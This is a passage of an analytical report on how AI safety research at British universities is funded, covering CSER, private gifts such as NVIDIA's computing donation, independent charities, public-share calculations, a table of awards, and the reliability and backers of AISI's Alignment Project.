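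Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012, and by June 2022 it had received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity now lists CSER as one of its three research centres.

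In March 2024, CSER (2024) published a statement of principles that several of its researchers had signed in a personal capacity. They called for openness, accountability and a wider range of views in the study of catastrophic risk. The statement does not mention funding, and Tallinn, a well-known donor to the field, also signed it, so it is not clear evidence that the signatories wanted to keep their distance from wealthy donors.

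CSER's survival is weak evidence that low overhead alone did not close FHI. Both centres studied similar risks and took philanthropic money, so low overhead should have put CSER in trouble too. But CSER may have had a different mix of funders, and $200,000 is far less than £13.3 million.

### Money that universities have accepted

British universities have continued to take private money for AI safety while their finances have worsened. Two examples are the Open Philanthropy post at King's College London and Christian Schroeder de Witt's Schmidt Sciences fellowship at Oxford. Some Alignment Project grants may also contain philanthropic money.

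The largest recent gift is in computing rather than cash. According to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), the chipmaker announced in October 2026 that it would give British AI safety research $50 million of computing a year for five years, with Imperial among the beneficiaries. NVIDIA can set its own price on its computing, but even allowing for that, the gift is several times the size of the Alignment Project.

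Free computing adds nothing to a project's overhead, but a group that uses it will still need UKRI, a foundation or the university to pay its researchers, and each of those sources will bring a shortfall. Accepting the gift from NVIDIA also raises a question of independence, since the company's main business is selling chips to the companies whose models safety researchers study. Researchers who use NVIDIA's computing might hesitate to recommend limits on computing, although nobody has reported such a case.

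These examples show that deficits have not stopped universities from accepting private money. They don't show whether universities accept most of what donors offer, because universities seldom mention the gifts they decline.

### Working outside the university

A researcher who finds the university too slow can work for a charity instead. FHI's former governance team became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says the team left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions and has done very well since. Other former FHI staff joined or founded non-profit organisations.

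An independent charity can hire an engineer in weeks and pay whatever its donors will support. FHI had to fit its staff into Oxford's pay scales and struggled to appoint people without conventional academic careers. But the charity has to cover all its costs, because it has no overseas master's students or block grant to make up a shortfall. Coefficient Giving typically adds 15 percent to direct costs for organisations outside universities. At that rate, the charity would receive £184,000 for the basic project, £8,000 more than a university would get. The added £24,000 would have to cover its office, payroll and insurance.

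Researchers who leave a university for a charity may also lose access to the university's library and computing cluster, and a charity can't award PhDs or offer permanent academic posts. FHI's senior staff considered leaving Oxford but valued the association too much to go. Some researchers keep a university post while a charity employs their assistants or pays for their events. This is easier for an established professor than for someone who needs the university to sponsor a visa.

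These charities make it hard to measure caution from the funding of university groups alone. When a foundation-funded team leaves a university, the remaining groups get a larger share of their money from public sources, even if none of them has turned down a foundation's grant.

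## Whether British AI safety groups depend on public money

Public money pays for much of the AI safety research in British universities, but published records of awards are too incomplete to show what share of any one group's income is public. There is better evidence on how reliable that money is.

### A test of dependence

One measure of dependence is the share of a group's income that comes from public bodies:

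Public share = public income ÷ total income

How much a group depends on public money varies with what counts as public. Suppose a group runs three projects, each identical to the basic two-year safety project in the earlier examples. UKRI pays for one, a foundation that adds 10 percent for overhead pays for another, and the Alignment Project pays for the third, with overhead at its flat rate of 20 percent of labour costs. The three grants total £578,400.

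| What counts as public | Public money | Divided by | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI only | £216,000 | £578,400 | 37% |
| UKRI and the Alignment Project | £402,400 | £578,400 | 70% |
| The same, without OpenAI's fifth of the Alignment Project | £363,700 | £578,400 | 63% |
| UKRI, the Alignment Project and QR, as a share of full economic cost | £467,200 | £810,000 | 58% |

The last row is calculated as if universities spread QR evenly, so that it covers 28 percent of each shortfall. The same group's funding can therefore be counted as 37 percent or 70 percent public.

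A group depends on public money in a stronger sense if it could not replace that money. Whether it could depends on what each award pays for, when it ends, and who else would pay for the same thing for as long. Postdocs are the easiest to move between funders, because UKRI, AISI and the foundations all pay for them. PhD students are harder to move, because most other grants are shorter than a PhD. A group that gets its students from the UKRI doctoral centre at King's and Imperial might find new money for every postdoc and still be unable to admit another student.

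Replacing a grant also takes time. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund was fairly quick, as the timetable given to applicants promised a decision about eight to ten weeks after the first form. A postdoc with three months left on a contract could just about have waited that long. But the fund closed in August 2025, and it was small. The UK government launched it with £5 million, enough for 25 grants of the maximum size.

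The Challenge Fund also asked for research that would not happen without its money. If applicants answered truthfully, every project it funded depended on a public grant, even if the group running it got most of its income from foundations and did not itself depend on public money.

### Awards at six universities

Some awards to safety researchers are easy to find. Adel Bibi, who works on machine learning in Oxford's engineering department, leads a project on AI agents that work through a computer's operating system, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*. The project is one of 20 in AISI's Systemic scheme, on which AISI spent at most £4 million in total.

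ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme uses public money to fund mathematicians and computer scientists at institutions including Oxford, Edinburgh and UCL. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists each project as active or closed. Among private funders, Open Philanthropy recommended $264,666 for a project at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government on protecting advanced AI systems from cyber theft, according to the grant record that Longterm Wiki quotes.

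The table adds awards from earlier in this account. A dash marks a missing figure.

| University | Group or project | Funder | Sum | Dates or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Bibi, safety of AI agents | AISI | Up to £200,000 | 12 months, planned from February 2025 |
| Oxford | Alessandro Abate, certifying AI agents | ARIA | Part of £59 million | Active |
| Oxford | Blavatnik School, protecting AI systems | Open Philanthropy | $264,666 | Two years; award dated November 2024 |
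| Oxford | Witt Lab, leader's fellowships | Royal Academy of Engineering, Schmidt Sciences, EPSRC | — | EPSRC fellowship about to begin |
| Cambridge | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Survival and Flourishing Fund | More than $200,000 | Total by June 2022 |
| Edinburgh | Ohad Kammar, mathematical foundations | ARIA | Part of £59 million | Closed |
| Imperial and King's | Doctoral centre in safe and trusted AI | UKRI | — | — |
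| Imperial | Computing for safety research | NVIDIA | Part of $50 million a year | Five years, announced October 2026 |
| King's | Postdoc on signs of deception in models | Open Philanthropy | Salary of £45,031 to £63,350 a year | Until 31 October 2027 |
| UCL | Fabio Zanasi, probabilistic processes | ARIA | Part of £59 million | Closed |

The table does not show what share of any group's funding is public. It leaves out QR, the salaries of permanent academics and ordinary EPSRC project grants, and those grants may be the largest public source for some of these researchers. Cambridge's safety researchers may have public grants even though the university's only row shows private funding. The table also leaves out the Alignment Project, because AISI's announcement of the awards gives the fund's total but not the amount for each team.

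More searching would fill only some of these gaps. UKRI's grants database lists investigators and universities, not research groups, so anyone adding up a group's income has to decide who belongs to the group and which of their grants are about safety. A professor of formal verification might have one grant for checking aircraft software and another for checking neural networks, and use both to pay the same postdoc.

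It is even harder to tell how much of a joint award goes to each university. The government put an initial £8 million into its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024. According to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, the ten partners include Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and several other government bodies. Oxford's share could be most of the £8 million or very little of it.

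Foundations sometimes combine grants in the same way. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) names many academic recipients, grouped by research topic, but gives a single total of $16,604,737, so readers cannot work out how much any one laboratory received.

Even so, the table shows that not every safety project depends on public grants. Open Philanthropy pays for the post at King's and supported the Blavatnik project. The Blavatnik award, at about £200,000, is as large as the biggest grant available from AISI's Systemic scheme. The Witt Lab has both public and private funders, so losing one fellowship would probably hurt it less than losing the Open Philanthropy money would hurt the King's project.

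It is easier to argue that the ARIA projects depend on public money. Many of the researchers come from fields such as category theory and programming languages, which existed long before AI safety attracted grants. If ARIA's money stopped, permanent academics in these fields would still have jobs and students, and might return to their original subjects. Their research groups would survive but might stop working on safety.

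ARIA also funds teams at York, Bristol, Birmingham, Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde, which are not the first universities people associate with AI safety. A foundation whose staff mostly know researchers in Oxford and Cambridge may never come across these teams, so a public programme with an open call could be their only realistic way into the field. Confirming this would require the teams' full grant records.

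At least seven of the theory projects have closed, including those at Edinburgh and UCL. Finding out whether their former teams still work on AI safety, and who pays for it, could directly test whether public money is replaceable. Nobuko Yoshida's first ARIA project at Oxford has closed, but she and Dave Parker also lead a project on guarantees for AI used in business processes, which the University of Oxford announced in April 2025. ARIA funds that project too, so it does not show that she could manage without the agency. ARIA's page also advertises rolling funding for cybersecurity, which may suit only some of the former teams.

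### How reliable the Alignment Project has been

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. On 20 February 2026, British ministers announced that the fund had grown to £27 million and had funded its first 60 projects, in eight countries. Nearly half of the additional £12 million came from OpenAI. A second round would open that summer, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* and the AI Security Institute.

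By August the project's website stated instead that the AI Security Institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The notice gives no reason. The reason could be a lack of money, a lack of staff or a change of priorities, and whether the scheme returns may depend on which it was.

The notice concerns new applications, so researchers who already had grants lost nothing. A 24-month project that began in spring 2026 would still run until spring 2028. Those planning to apply lost the most. Any group that was counting on the summer round to fund a postdoc whose contract ended in September 2026 learned with little warning that it needed another funder.

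There were probably many such groups. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, and at most about 7.5 percent succeeded. AISI shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets, but 41 of them still received no grant. Those 41 had strong proposals and good reason to apply again.

Those 41 would also make a good comparison group. If AISI asked them in 2027 whether their projects had gone ahead, the answers would show how easily researchers can replace this kind of money. If 30 had found another funder, the Alignment Project would look useful but replaceable. If only five had, the 60 winners probably depended on it. The comparison would be imperfect, because reviewers thought the losing proposals weaker and other funders might agree.

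ARIA did much the same when it cancelled its second call in part of Safeguarded AI. In both cases the public funder gave less than researchers could reasonably expect, but didn't take back what it had awarded. FTX's failure was worse because it also affected grants already awarded. On this evidence, a public grant is fairly safe once a university has signed the agreement, but an announcement about next year's grants is a poor basis for hiring.

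One award that went abroad pays for five researchers to work full time for two years at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, on whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them (ELLIS Institute, 2026). Two other winning projects include members of one Stanford department, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. One will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous AI system, and the other will study what data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. The awards are substantial, averaging about £450,000, but British groups have to compete with teams like these to win them.

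### Whether the Alignment Project is public

The AI Security Institute describes the fund's backers as governments, companies, venture capital and philanthropies. Its February announcement gave a figure only for OpenAI's contribution. OpenAI provided 21 percent, so public bodies provided at most 79 percent, and probably much less, because Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and other private backers also contributed. The original £15 million also came from both public and private sources.

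Funders who contribute to a programme do not necessarily share control of it. OpenAI said its contribution would not affect which projects won funding, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, and AISI oversees the selection. The ELLIS Institute names the science department, which includes AISI, as the source of its grant and does not mention OpenAI.

The fund is therefore best counted as mixed when calculating a group's public share, and as public when judging whether the money could disappear. A later round might be a fifth smaller if OpenAI withdrew, but if AISI did, nobody would be left to assess proposals or sign agreements. The private backers could give directly to universities instead, as Schmidt Sciences already does, but they would probably fund different people on different terms.

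The Alignment Project is relevant to the claim that safety groups are cautious about private money. Any British academic who applied could first read the list of backers, which included companies whose models safety researchers study. Those who applied were evidently willing to take such money through a government institute, though they might be less willing to take it directly from OpenAI.

### Public AI awards in 2026

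Most of the large public AI awards of 2026 are for making AI more capable, cheaper or more widely used. In June UKRI announced two AI research laboratories, one led by Oxford and the other by UCL, which will share up to £60 million from EPSRC. Each receives about £8 million at first, and the remaining £44 million depends on an assessment that UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026.

Neither the Oxford laboratory nor the UCL laboratory has safety as its main purpose. The Oxford laboratory's stated areas are new learning algorithms, human-centred AI and robots. Its leader, Jakob Foerster, wants AI that is more efficient, more open and "better aligned with human needs", and only the last of these aims sounds like safety research. The UCL laboratory will develop open-source models that run on widely available hardware. Its leader, David Barber, says current systems still give inaccurate answers, so some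 of its work could make AI more dependable. Counting the two laboratories' £60 million as safety funding would more than double the apparent size of ARIA's programme.

Safety researchers may still benefit from the new laboratories. Each has £2 million for at least ten PhD students, and the money will last six years, according to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*. That is long enough to cover a whole PhD, unlike most safety grants. The government is also providing computing worth tens of millions of pounds. A student who joins the Oxford laboratory to study learning algorithms could write a thesis on how those algorithms go wrong.

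The 20 Turing AI Fellowships that UKRI announced in November have less to do with AI safety. Seventeen went to experts in other disciplines who will use AI in their own research, and three went to AI researchers under a scheme for attracting them to Britain. Even if the project on dark matter and trustworthy AI counts as safety research, it is one of 20 fellowships, which are worth a little under £2 million each on average.

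The government's October plan is more promising. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets aside an additional £120 million for AISI, to pay for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. The item on AISI gives no sum for university grants. AISI could repeat the Alignment Project at its full £27 million for less than a quarter of the new money, but it could also spend all £120 million on its own staff and computers. Britain would then have more publicly funded safety research, but university groups would have no more income and might lose some postdocs to AISI.

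The same plan includes £100 million of government money for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, though the credits will cost the companies less than their face value to provide. A university partner in the laboratory would find it as hard as an Alignment Project team does to label its funding public or private.

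### Why groups rely on public grants

Public funders may have more to give than philanthropic ones. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, or about $14 million a year over two years once OpenAI's share is excluded. Excluding the other private backers' money would lower that figure, possibly below $12 million, but it does not include ARIA's £59 million.

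If this is the main reason, we would expect groups to take private money whenever they can get it. The King's post and the Blavatnik project are consistent with that, but they are only cases in which somebody accepted the money.

Better cost recovery could explain why a finance office prefers UKRI, which pays £40,000 more than a foundation for the basic safety project. It does little to explain why hundreds of institutions applied to the Alignment Project, whose flat rate brings in only £10,400 more than the foundation over two years. A university that successfully claimed full overhead from AISI would have a stronger financial reason to apply.

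Eligibility probably matters more than it first appears. British academics compete with one another for UKRI grants, but in the Alignment Project they faced applicants from 42 countries, including non-profits and companies. A competent British group that would lose to Stanford there might still win an EPSRC grant. The AI Security Institute also told applicants that it would consider their type of organisation when deciding on funding, so a start-up and a university asking for the same amount might receive different packages.

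Academic prestige is the hardest explanation to test. The ELLIS Institute said it was proud of its government grant, and Stanford and Oxford both published news stories about theirs, but universities announce private gifts just as enthusiastically. Promotion committees may think more of a research council fellowship than of a foundation grant that nobody outside the foundation reviewed, but a researcher who takes the only grant on offer doesn't show which they would have preferred.

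The Alignment Project's flat rate differs little from what a foundation pays, which counts against cost recovery as the reason for the scheme's popularity. Four-year private funding is scarce, which suggests that groups rely on UKRI for PhD students partly because of eligibility and grant length. For postdocs, the size of public budgets is the most plausible explanation, but prestige would lead to the same choices. Separating the two would require evidence from researchers who had offers from both public and private funders for the same work.

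A foundation could test the effect of overhead by letting British universities claim their full TRAC overhead in one call, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether more of them applied than in the previous call.
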